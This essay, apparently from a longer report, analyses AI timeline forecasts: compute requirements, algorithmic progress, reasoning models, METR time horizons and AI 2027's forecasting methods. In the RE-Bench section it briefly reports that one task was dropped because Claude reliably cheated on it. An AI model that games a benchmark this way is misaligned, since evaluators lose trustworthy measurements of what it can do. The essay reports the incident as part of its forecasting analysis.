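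He also had to change the research inputs. With Davidson's 1.25 doublings of software efficiency per doubling of research, efficiency triples every year only if research effort grows by a factor of 2.4 a year, since 2.4^1.25 is about 3. Using the measured rate therefore means assuming that research effort grows that fast, and the forecast is too early if it can't keep doing so.

Crox's overall estimate for full automation was around 2030, later than the 2028 in the table. It was an average of three scenarios, in which full automation came in 2026, 2027–28 and 2035.

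### Where 2e32 comes from

Crox replaced the brain with the AI of late 2024 as the starting point. His calculation has three inputs:

- The best systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1, had about 1e27 effective FLOP, in 2022 algorithms.
- These systems could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks.
- Going from 1% to 100% of tasks takes six OOMs, of which two take AI from 1% to 20% and four take it from 20% to 100%.

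Going from 1% to 20% takes about 4.3 doublings, and going from 2.5% to 20% takes three. If each doubling needs the same increase in compute, AI at 2.5% still needs 1.4 of the first two OOMs, plus the other four, for a total of 5.4. Increasing 1e27 FLOP by 5.4 OOMs gives about 2.5e32 FLOP, close to Crox's rounded 2e32.

Crox lowered Davidson's compute requirement by either 3.7 or 2.7 orders of magnitude, depending on which year's algorithms Davidson's estimate assumes. Davidson's written report gives 1e36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, but the online model labels the same number as 2022 algorithms. Crox's estimate is 2e32 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, which is 3.7 orders of magnitude below the online model's figure. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, Crox's estimate equals about 2e33 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which is 2.7 orders of magnitude below the written report's figure.

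The 2.5% is the weakest of the three inputs. Crox thought anything from 1% to 10% was reasonable and admitted that the range was hard to ground in data. He cited tests in which AI did about as well on research engineering tasks as people working for a few hours, and interviews in which AI researchers expected early automation to come mostly from software engineering. Neither the tests nor the interviews measure the share of research work that AI can take over, and a test made up of short, self-contained tasks leaves out much of what researchers do.

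Crox offered a rough check based on pay. If AI can do 1% of the work of a researcher who earns $500,000 a year, it should be worth about $500 a month to that researcher, and he thought the true value was probably higher. By the same reasoning, 2.5% is worth about $1,000 a month. That is plausible, but people also pay for tools that make them faster without replacing any of their tasks.

An error in the starting share has a fairly small effect on the requirement. With the same gap of six OOMs, a starting share of 1% gives 1e33 FLOP and a share of 10% gives about 3e31, a difference of 1.5 OOMs, or less than a year and a half of growth at 12 times a year. The size of the gap matters more. In his conservative scenario, Crox combined a share of 1% with a gap of eight OOMs and got 1e35 FLOP.

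An advantage of starting from current systems is that the estimate is largely unaffected by past algorithmic progress. If algorithms had improved by a factor of 6 a year since 2022 instead of 3, 2024 systems would have more effective compute, but the requirement would rise by the same factor. The remaining distance would still be 5.4 OOMs, and only future growth would affect the date.

### Was the old growth rate 2.5 or 3.6 times a year?

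Crox gives the original model's growth in effective compute as 2.5 times a year, while Astral Codex Ten gives 3.6 for Cotra and Davidson. The lower figure follows from the model's settings, in which world output grows 3% a year, the share of it spent on chips grows 19%, the share of chips in the largest run grows 55%, and software improves by roughly 30%. These multiply to about 2.5.

That product leaves out the falling price of computation, which probably explains the difference. If a dollar buys about 45% more FLOP each year, the total becomes 3.6, and Astral Codex Ten lists price among its factors. But the same article gives 3.6 as Epoch's figure for physical compute alone, which it multiplies by 3.0 for algorithms to get growth of 10.7 times a year. Alexander may therefore have used the physical compute figure by mistake.

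### What did the 2020 report get wrong?

In 2026, Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten that Cotra had been right about nearly everything except algorithmic progress, which she put at about 30% a year and he put at 200%. He thought that correcting this number would have brought her forecast very close to current ones. Two years after her report, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed. He had also criticised her for using single values instead of probability distributions in some places.

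A critic on LessWrong replied that the compute requirement was always the hard part, and that Cotra had got it seriously wrong. Multiplying rough guesses works when each is off by a factor of two or so, because the errors partly cancel, but not when one of them has no connection to reality. The critic took the evolution anchor, which consists mostly of computation by tiny worms, as a sign that the method had lost that connection.

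Alexander responds that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so keeping only the medium-horizon anchor would barely change the forecast. The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show the medium-horizon anchor is correct. He also says METR's tests rule out the short-horizon anchor, because AI can already do tasks that take people much longer than seconds. This confuses the two meanings of "horizon", since a model trained with a short horizon length may well complete long tasks.

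His claim about the single number needs a second correction. In Cotra's model, halving the compute requirement every three years already gives a roughly 1,000-fold gain by 2050. If the limit for an anchor is 1,000, faster progress only reaches the limit sooner, and the median hardly moves. Without the limits, her forecasts for spending and chip prices, combined with algorithms that improve threefold a year, reach 1e35 FLOP in about 2033. Removing the limits seems reasonable, because at the measured rate algorithms would have passed a gain of 100 in 2024 and 1,000 in 2026. But setting those limits was a separate mistake from assuming too slow a rate of progress.

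A rough calculation compares the two explanations, using either Cotra's median requirement of about 1e35 FLOP or Kokotajlo's 3e29, both for 2020 algorithms. For measured growth, it assumes that physical compute keeps growing by a factor of 5 a year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of 3.

| | Requirement of 1e35 FLOP | Requirement of 3e29 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's growth | about 2050 | about 2031 |
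| Measured growth | about 2030 | late 2025 |

Correcting only the growth gives about 2030, and correcting only the requirement gives almost the same date. A forecaster who now expects transformative AI around 2030 could therefore agree with either Alexander or his critic. Correcting both in full gives late 2025, which has passed without transformative AI. This counts only slightly against making both corrections in full, because 3e29 was a median, so there was an even chance that the true requirement was higher.

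Alexander has the better evidence, since researchers have measured algorithmic progress, if only roughly, and nobody has measured the compute requirement. But he cites Crox's estimate of 2030 as the result of putting Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model. Epoch's growth rates alone gave late 2034, and the rest of the change came from a lower compute requirement, which depends on the guess of 2.5%.

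## How did the reasoning models of 2024 and 2025 change the estimates?

All the forecasts up to this point treat effective training compute as a fair measure of what a model can do. That became harder to defend in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely known reasoning model. The full version, o1, did far better than its likely predecessor, GPT-4o, on maths and science tests. Yet Epoch AI estimates in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* that OpenAI probably used less than 20% more compute to train o1 than GPT-4o.

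### How a reasoning model learns

A reasoning model starts as an ordinary language model, which learns during pre-training to predict the next word in a huge amount of human text. The developer then trains it further with reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts difficult problems, mostly in mathematics and programming, whose answers a computer can check, and the developer rewards the chains of thought that end in a correct answer. RL improves the model's reasoning and teaches it to make good use of much longer chains of thought, which take more compute per question.

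The RL stage was cheap at first. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, disclosed more than its rivals about how it trained R1, a model from January 2025 with scores close to o1's. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* has estimates for R1 and two other models:

| Model | Compute for RL | Share of pre-training compute |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 6e23 FLOP | about 20% |
| Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra | about 1e23 FLOP | under 1% |
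| Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning | under 1e20 FLOP | under 0.01% |

The two smaller figures are poor estimates of the compute needed to advance the frontier, because Nvidia and Microsoft first trained their models on reasoning generated by other companies' models. OpenAI hasn't published its totals. A chart from the launch of o3 implies that o3 used ten times as much RL compute as o1, and OpenAI released o3 only four months after o1.

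These figures also bear on Cotra's question about horizon length. In RL, unlike in pre-training, the model may get feedback only at the end of an attempt. At Cotra's rate of three or four words per subjective second, an attempt of 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words) would have a horizon of about 40 minutes, which is in her medium class. R1 generated about 2 trillion tokens during RL, equivalent to 200 million such attempts. Cotra's formula gives a requirement of around 1e14 samples, though for a much larger model.

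A model that has already learned a lot with a very short horizon seems to need little training with a longer one, at least on problems with checkable answers. This seems to be the best reason to lower the compute requirement itself. It mostly counts against the medium and long horizon anchors, which assume that nearly all the training has a longer horizon.

### What is the gain worth in pre-training?

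To keep a single compute figure, a forecaster can convert the improvement into the extra pre-training that would have had the same effect. Epoch AI calls this the compute-equivalent gain, and calculates it in three steps:

1. Take a family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and fit an S-shaped curve that relates pre-training compute to benchmark scores.
2. Read off how much compute the curve requires for the reasoning model's score.
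3. Divide that by the training compute of the ordinary model it was built on.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times more pre-training compute to match o1. For other tests and pairs of models, the estimates range from 1 to 100 times, with a central estimate of around 10. Epoch AI also compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with and without extended thinking. The reasoning training and the longer thinking contributed about equally to the gain. Because the two gains multiply, a total gain of 10 times means a little over three times from each.

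The estimate is rough because Epoch had to guess which models formed a pair, and because the gain grows with the number of tokens the model is allowed to use. The largest gains may also correspond to training runs that nobody could carry out, because there isn't enough text for them.

The gain also depends on the subject. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain with its largest thinking budget was four times higher on competition maths than on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning models did essentially no better than ordinary ones on about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch looked at. AI research includes choosing experiments as well as writing code, so a tenfold gain may be too high an estimate for the research as a whole.

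A forecaster who counts only physical FLOP will treat a tenfold gain as reducing the requirement by one order of magnitude. In effective compute, the requirement stays the same and the gain counts as algorithmic progress, equal to about two years' worth at a rate of 3 times a year. But Ho and colleagues' benchmark-based rate of 6 times a year already includes some of the gain, so a forecaster who uses that rate and then adds the whole gain will count part of it twice.

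### GPT-5 and the missing costs

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. The earlier GPT models had each used about 100 times more than the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have used 1e27 FLOP of pre-training compute if OpenAI had followed that pattern.

Epoch AI explains the choice with a simplified example. Before reasoning models, developers typically spent about 100 times more compute on pre-training than on everything afterwards, so pre-training GPT-4.5 might have cost $200 million and the rest $2 million. With the new methods, spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on the rest gives equal performance.

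Epoch thinks OpenAI did as much RL on a smaller model as it could in the time it had. Applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have needed more experiments and more training problems, and competitors such as Anthropic were already ahead in coding.

GPT-5 scores 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 scores about 138, even though it used more training compute.

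Epoch expected this to be temporary, because RL compute was growing much faster than total training compute. If RL compute starts at R1's 6e23 FLOP and grows tenfold every four months, it reaches Grok 4's total training compute, about 5e26 FLOP, in roughly a year. After that, RL compute can grow only as fast as total training compute, which Epoch estimates is growing about fourfold a year. Epoch therefore predicted that "GPT-6" would use more compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since called the training run for GPT-6 Astra its largest ever.

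More chips may not be enough to keep scaling RL. Developers also need varied, difficult problems, and skills learned on mathematics and code may not carry over to less clearly defined work. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how performance grows with RL compute. They noted that the field had no methods for predicting this growth comparable to those for pre-training. Forecasters who extend a trend in RL compute therefore have weaker evidence than Cotra had for pre-training in 2020.

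It is also unclear what the total should include. If a large model writes the practice material for a small one, some of the large model's training compute should arguably count toward the small one's total. The usual totals also leave out experiments. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* cites media reports that experiments took up most of OpenAI's compute in 2024.

### Are the gains too expensive to continue?

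Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks RL is a poor replacement for more pre-training. *How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) compares two charts that OpenAI published with o1, both showing scores on AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition. The score rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times more compute per answer, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times more RL compute. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more RL compute. OpenAI's chart for o3 has a similar slope, rising from 26% to 88% with 10,000 times more RL compute.

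Ord estimates that matching the gain from 100 times more pre-training compute takes about a million times more RL compute. Earlier estimates suggest that the same gain takes about 1,000 times more compute per answer, and RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude, six instead of three.

By these exchange rates, each tenfold increase in RL is worth about 2.2 times more pre-training. The price of that increase depends on how much RL the developer already does:

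| RL compute, relative to pre-training | Total training compute (pre-training = 1) | Increase over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

At the top of the table, a developer gets a gain worth 2.2 times more pre-training for only 9% more compute. Once RL and pre-training use equal compute, the next such gain takes 5.5 times more compute, so pre-training becomes the more efficient way to improve the model. A chart that xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 had already reached this point, and Ord thought the other leading companies were probably not far off. Another million-fold increase in RL would require replacing each of the 200,000 chips used for Grok 4 with five data centres of 200,000 chips each.

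Longer thinking still improves results, but it uses more compute for every answer. Ord estimates that the first reasoning models took only about 1% more compute to train than the models they were built on, but used roughly 30 times more compute per answer for their best results. By his conversion, 30 times more thinking is worth about ten times more pre-training, which is as large as Epoch's whole compute-equivalent gain. The conversion is too rough to be conclusive, but it fits Ord's view that longer thinking accounts for most of the gain, not half.

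The compute needed to run reasoning models affects automation even if the training requirement falls. If each AI researcher needs 30 times more compute, the same chips can run only a thirtieth as many. A company could still run billions of copies if training took 1e36 FLOP, Davidson's best guess. But if training took many orders of magnitude less, the company would have far fewer chips when the model arrived, and a factor of 30 could determine whether AI replaced the research staff or only assisted them.

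Epoch AI replied in February 2026 with *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* It agreed that RL helps largely by making longer outputs useful, and that new, harder tasks are expensive at first. But it estimated that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, or about fivefold a year.

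Epoch also doubted the figure of 10,000 because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis of its o1 charts, there were few data points, and the slope depends on the training method. In one study, at much smaller scale than o1, a newer RL method improved more than twice as fast with compute as a standard one. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient when it was such a small part of the training cost.

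Epoch had reasonable doubts about the slope but no measurement from a frontier model to replace it with. As Epoch points out, costs are falling, so high running costs needn't last, though they could still delay automation. If the first AI able to replace a researcher costs ten times as much as the researcher, and its cost falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, it becomes competitive after 12 to 17 months.

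Another reply is that Ord's measure mixes up longer thinking with larger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* proposes comparing the AI's cost with what a human would cost for the same task. Suppose an AI does a one-hour job for $10 when a person would charge $100, and its successor does an eight-hour job for $80 when a person would charge $800. The successor uses eight times as much compute, but AI labour is no less competitive because it still costs a tenth as much as the person. Ord's worry applies when the AI's cost rises relative to the human's.

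### Did progress speed up?

According to Epoch AI, the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The series for models without reasoning runs from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, so the two rates cover mostly different periods. Reasoning may not explain the whole difference, because companies also changed their budgets and data over those years.

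Scores jumped with the reasoning models and then rose faster than before. In December 2024, o1 scored 142.7 and the best model without reasoning scored 135.2, a gap equal to more than a year of progress at the earlier pace. From o1 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the top score rose by another 20 points, or about 13 a year, which a one-off improvement would not explain.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* tested the change more formally by fitting several curves to four measures of progress and checking how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the measures (the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks) showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models.

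The timing of the speedup only partly matches the release of o1-preview. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change in the ECI to April 2024, five months before that release, and the change in time horizons to October 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the ECI's growth rose from about 8 points a year to about 15, but warns that the scores from before 2023 are very uncertain.

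Agreement between the ECI and time horizons may also be weaker evidence than it seems. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the spacing of ECI scores depends on the statistical model's assumptions. Developers also train models for the kinds of tasks in benchmarks, which might have artificially sped up growth in both measures. This is hard to rule out because reasoning models improve most on problems that are easy to check, and most benchmarks consist of such problems.

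A forecast depends mainly on how long the faster pace lasts. The table assumes that automated AI research was six OOMs of effective compute away in late 2024, that effective compute had been growing 12-fold a year, and that a rise from 6 to 14 ECI points a year means effective compute grows by each OOM 2.3 times as fast.

| Effect of reasoning models | Time to cross six OOMs |
|---|---|
| None | 5.6 years |
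| A single tenfold gain | 4.6 years |
| Faster growth for 18 months, then the old rate | 3.6 years |
| Faster growth throughout | 2.4 years |

(The times leave out any help that AI gives to research.)

*METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizable share of compute spending. This is close to the view in the third row. The ECI showed no slowdown by June 2026, as its top score had risen at about 15 points a year since December. If Ord was right, RL should have become expensive by then, so either developers had made it more efficient or other improvements were driving progress.

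### Which forecasters changed their minds?

Ege Erdil of Epoch AI was among those who expected faster progress because of the new models. He had estimated that the reinforcement learning (RL) stage of R1 cost DeepSeek only about $1 million, when leading companies often spent tens of millions on pre-training. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* explains that RL budgets could therefore quickly grow by a few more orders of magnitude, which was part of his reason for predicting an acceleration in 2025. The Epoch Capabilities Index supports his prediction, so far as the index can be trusted.

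John Crox used o1 as the starting point when he reran Davidson's model, but his central scenario didn't assume that reasoning methods had made algorithms improve any faster. If they had raised the rate of improvement from about 3x a year to 10x or more, he thought his aggressive scenario, with full automation in 2026, might be the closest to reality.

Ord drew the opposite conclusion, that the shift to RL and longer thinking "lengthens timelines", because adding compute will bring less progress than people had expected. The two could both be right, because Ord compares progress with what it would be if pre-training kept scaling well, while Erdil compares it with the pace of 2024.

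Scott Alexander saw no large change. In Astral Codex Ten, he describes the arrival of longer thinking in 2024 as one of only two kinks in the history of AI progress. He thinks it was probably too small to matter much to a forecast that spans twelve orders of magnitude, and it affected time horizons, which Cotra hadn't tried to predict. He also doubts that it was the kind of new paradigm Yudkowsky had in mind.

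The arithmetic supports Alexander for Cotra's 2020 forecast, where a gain of one OOM covers a twelfth of the distance and saves about two and a half years out of thirty. The same gain mattered more to anyone forecasting in late 2024, when only 5.4 OOMs remained by Crox's estimate. The gain is also small only if it happens once. If reasoning training also sped up progress in every later year, it could have a larger effect than any other correction to Cotra's growth rates.

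### Can one compute figure still work?

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project replaced effective compute with the ECI as the default measure on its forecasting website. It said the idea of training compute as a single number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught". Another reason it gave was that effective compute measures how much training would be needed to reach equal capability, so the result depends on how capability is measured. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's effective compute would be four times higher if the measure were competition maths instead of science questions.

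The model behind the website still uses effective compute. It treats the ECI as a linear function of the logarithm of effective compute, set so that the current level corresponds to an ECI of 161 and current growth to 15 points a year. Each OOM therefore always adds the same number of points, an assumption that doesn't easily fit the past. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, an ECI growth rate of 15 points a year means that each OOM adds about 13 points. At the same growth in compute, the 6 points a year of models without reasoning mean that each OOM adds only 5. Either effective compute began to grow much faster in 2024, or each OOM began to add more points than before.

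Commenters on *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, another LessWrong post, disagreed about a similar case. Some saw reasoning training as ordinary algorithmic progress, like the transformer before it. Others suspected that it is improper to compare models by training compute when one uses far more compute per answer. Their suspicion seems fair for the half or more of the gain that comes from longer thinking. A better training method reduces the compute needed for a result, but longer thinking partly moves that compute from training to use.

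In Davidson's 2023 framework, developers could already make up for a smaller training run by running the AI for longer. Each training requirement therefore assumes a certain amount of compute per task, and changes if that amount changes. Forecasters could include RL too, by estimating what combination of pre-training, RL and compute per answer a milestone needs. This would be more accurate, but they would have to guess three numbers, and they already struggled to guess one.

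The phrase "in 2020 algorithms" has also become harder to interpret. OpenAI released o1 in 2024, within the two to five years that Davidson's thought experiment allows the experts of 2020. If those experts would have discovered reasoning training themselves, the old requirement already includes its benefit. Counting a further tenfold gain towards effective compute would then make the milestone look one order of magnitude closer than it is.

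## How did AI 2027 turn agent benchmarks into a forecast?

By late 2024, AI agents (language models that can run programs and work through a task in many steps) could attempt some AI research tasks, and researchers could test them against people on the same tasks. This gave forecasters something to extrapolate other than training compute. AI 2027, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, relied on two such tests to estimate when AI would take over coding.

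### RE-Bench

METR released RE-Bench in November 2024. It consists of seven machine-learning engineering tasks of the kind that staff at AI companies do, such as writing a script to train a model or making existing code run faster. A program scores the work on each task. A solution scores 0 if it is as good as the one supplied at the start and 1 if it is as good as a reference solution. METR had skilled people work on the tasks for up to eight hours.

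In *Timelines Forecast*, the AI 2027 supplement on dates, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) report results for five of the seven tasks. The median person scored 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI at the time, scored about 0.6, close to the median person's eight-hour score.

That comparison overstates the AI's ability, because Claude's score came from making many attempts and keeping the best one, which works only if something can tell which attempt is best. In METR's tests, agents checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour, while people checked about three times. Most research has no such score to check. Lifland and Jurkovic dropped the other two tasks, one because a model could succeed by luck if it tried often enough, and one because Claude reliably cheated.

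### How METR measures a time horizon

All the RE-Bench tasks take about a day, so older models score close to zero on them. To follow progress over several years, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) combined these seven tasks with 97 others that take between a minute and 30 hours, and 66 that take a few seconds. The shortest tasks include picking out which of four files is a shell script (three seconds). Mid-length tasks include fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (nine minutes), and the longest include speeding up a program for testing financial trades (eight hours).

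The team at METR timed professionals with about five years of experience on average. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. For 21 tasks nobody had a usable time, so the researchers estimated one. They then gave each model about eight attempts at every task, counted each attempt as a success or a failure, and fitted a curve for each model:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

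Here t is the length of the task, and h and β are the two numbers they fit. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons are about five times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86. With that β, a model with a 50% horizon of one hour would succeed at 80% of 12-minute tasks and 12% of ten-hour tasks.

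GPT-2, from 2019, has a 50% horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, has one of 110 minutes. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons shows them doubling about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days). The 80% horizon doubles at almost the same rate. If the trend continues, AI will have a 50% horizon of one working month (167 hours) around mid-2029. Models from 2024 and 2025 improved faster. Extending their trend gives a date in 2027, but it is based on only seven models.

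Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope than in any one model's horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts every model's horizon together. The horizon also depends on whose working times are used to measure the tasks. On a small set of METR's programming jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code, and the AI's results matched the contractors' times. Models did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those where the situation changes during the work, but improved at about the same rate on them as on cleaner ones.

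### Method one: extend the trend

Lifland and Jurkovic used both tests to forecast when the superhuman coder would arrive. Under their full definition, an AI company reaches this milestone when it can use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent doing the coding part of AI research 30 times as fast as the best engineer. The milestone doesn't include choosing the experiments.

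Their first method starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes and estimates when the horizon will be long enough. Jurkovic's central guess for the required horizon was a month and a half of human work, and Lifland's was ten years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. Lifland's figure is so high because it refers to tasks and human times like METR's. The corresponding figure for real work, timed on the best engineers, was six months. This 20-fold adjustment is large, but METR's comparison of contractors with maintainers suggests that it isn't absurd.

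AI 2027 uses a doubling time of 4.5 months, which is between METR's seven-month trend since 2019 and the faster recent trends. It also includes three possible shapes for the future trend: exponential, where every doubling takes 4.5 months; superexponential, where each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before; and subexponential, where each doubling takes longer than the one before. Lifland gave the first two a 45% chance each and the third 10%.

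The central values give these dates, counting from March 2025:

| | Doublings needed | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic: 1.5 months of work | 10 | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| Lifland: 10 years of work | 16 | April 2031 | April 2028 |

Lifland's threshold is 80 times higher than Jurkovic's. Reaching it takes 28 months longer on the exponential curve but only eight months longer on the superexponential one. So the shape of the curve, for which there was little evidence, matters about as much as the threshold.

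Lifland and Jurkovic added about four months to the dates in the table for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one month because companies have better models internally than they have released. The largest correction was for AI's help with research.

### The assumed research speed-up

In the simulation, AI speeds up the research that leads to the superhuman coder. Lifland and Jurkovic express this speedup as a multiplier on algorithmic progress. If the multiplier is 5, a company using AI makes as much progress in one week as it would in five weeks without it. They estimated that the multiplier was about 1.1 in early 2025. Lifland estimated it would reach 8.5 by the time the superhuman coder arrived, and Jurkovic estimated 5.5.

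Both assumed that half of AI progress in 2024 came from better algorithms and half from growth in compute, and that AI help speeds up only the algorithmic half. A multiplier of 8.5 on algorithmic progress therefore makes overall progress 4.75 times as fast. The simulation first calculates how many months the remaining work would take at the 2024 pace. It then shortens those months by a speedup that grows as the milestone approaches, so the last part of the work takes the least time.

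In *Takeoff Forecast*, the supplement on what happens after the superhuman coder is developed, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) guess that coding would be about 100 times faster but overall algorithmic progress only about five times faster, because running experiments and deciding what to try next would still take time.

The code miscalculated how the multiplier grows. With a starting value of 1.1 and a final value of 8.5, Lifland and Jurkovic meant the multiplier to be 1.87 halfway to the superhuman coder, but the program calculated 3.06. As a result, the program had overall progress at that point running at twice the 2024 pace instead of about 1.4 times. They later estimated that the mistake had made the median date about nine months earlier.

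### Method two: saturate a benchmark, then cross the gaps

Lifland gave more weight to the second method, which starts with the date when AI saturates RE-Bench. He and Jurkovic defined saturation as an average score of 1.5, roughly what the best human could reach in eight hours. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the record scores up to then and got a date in 2026. They had to assume the curve's ceiling, which they set at about 2.0, because it couldn't be determined from those scores. With a ceiling below 1.5, AI would never saturate the benchmark. The simulation uses each forecaster's own range of dates rather than the fitted date directly. Lifland's range runs from September 2025 to January 2031.

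An AI that saturates RE-Bench still can't do an engineer's job, so AI 2027 listed the remaining gaps and estimated how many months each would take to cross at the 2024 pace of progress. Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimates.

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
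| Work without tests or clear instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Speed and cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything they had missed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The first row comes from another extrapolation of time horizons, with a lower threshold than in the first method. Most of the other rows are much closer to guesses. For work without clear feedback, Lifland estimated three ranges by intuition and asked OpenAI's o3-mini to multiply them. The result was 0.8 to 45 months, which he thought seemed about right.

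FutureSearch's total is 32 months longer than Lifland's, and more than a third of the difference comes from feedback. Feedback also makes RE-Bench scores hard to interpret, because AI may do well on these tasks mainly by checking its score constantly. If so, removing the score could add a lot more than six months to the forecast.

Another objection, in the LessWrong discussion *Comments on AI 2027*, is that people are bad at knowing in advance which abilities a job requires, so each time AI crosses the known gaps, they discover new ones. Someone replied that it was generally clearer with earlier benchmarks that solving them would fall far short of superhuman coding, but conceded that people had made similar mistakes before, for instance about chess. The objection seems stronger than the reply, though Lifland and Jurkovic did allow five and a half months for unknown gaps in the last row of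 the table. It is hard to say whether that is enough, because they didn't know what those gaps were.

### The model's date and the forecaster's date

With Lifland's settings, the second method gives a median of December 2028. His own median was 2030.

| Median date of the superhuman coder | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending time horizons | August 2027 | 2027 | |
| Benchmark and gaps | December 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
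| All things considered | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

The last row accounts for events outside the models. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* explains why FutureSearch put its final date about a year later than its model's. Governments might intervene, China might invade Taiwan, a leading company might stumble, or the companies might not make the superhuman coder their top priority. The simulation leaves out these possibilities, so it makes sense that Lifland's own date was also later, but the size of the adjustment was a matter of judgement.

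In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, earlier than any of Lifland's medians. He and his colleagues defended the date by saying that 2027 was one of the most likely single years. The medians are later because the distributions have a long tail of late dates. For example, Lifland's 80% range for the second method runs from 2025 to beyond 2050.

The scenario's date didn't come from the supplements, either. In AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing in early 2024, and that Kokotajlo's median had moved later by the time they published. The team did the timelines forecast late in the project, when changing the year would have meant rewriting much of the story. Lifland says the forecast mainly explained their reasoning. Readers who saw the simulations next to the story could easily have thought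 the story was based on them.

### The compute behind the scenario

Neither method includes a compute requirement. Compute affects the forecasts only because its growth accounts for half of the assumed pace of progress, which slows if investment slows. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that compute would grow half as fast from 2029 if no superhuman coder had been developed by then.

The scenario does have a compute forecast, by another member of the team. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, projected that the world's stock of AI chips would grow tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027, to the equivalent of 100 million of Nvidia's H100s. He expected the leading company's share to rise to between 15% and 20%. Its computing power would then grow 3.4 times a year, enough for these training runs by the fictional company OpenBrain:

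| Model | Training period | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | October 2024 to May 2025 | 1e27 FLOP |
| Agent-1 | July 2025 to February 2026 | 4e27 FLOP |
| Agent-2 | April 2026 to March 2027 | 2e28 FLOP |
| Agent-3 | March to August 2027 | 1e28 FLOP more |
| Agent-4 | August to December 2027 | 1e28 FLOP more |

The last two runs continue the training of a large model from 2026. Over the months when AI goes from superhuman coding to superintelligence, total training compute therefore only doubles, from 2e28 to 4e28 FLOP. Almost all the improvement has to come from better algorithms, and Dean has the company divide its computing power accordingly:

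| Share of the company's compute | 2024 | 2026 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 13% |

(The remainder goes to monitoring the AI.)

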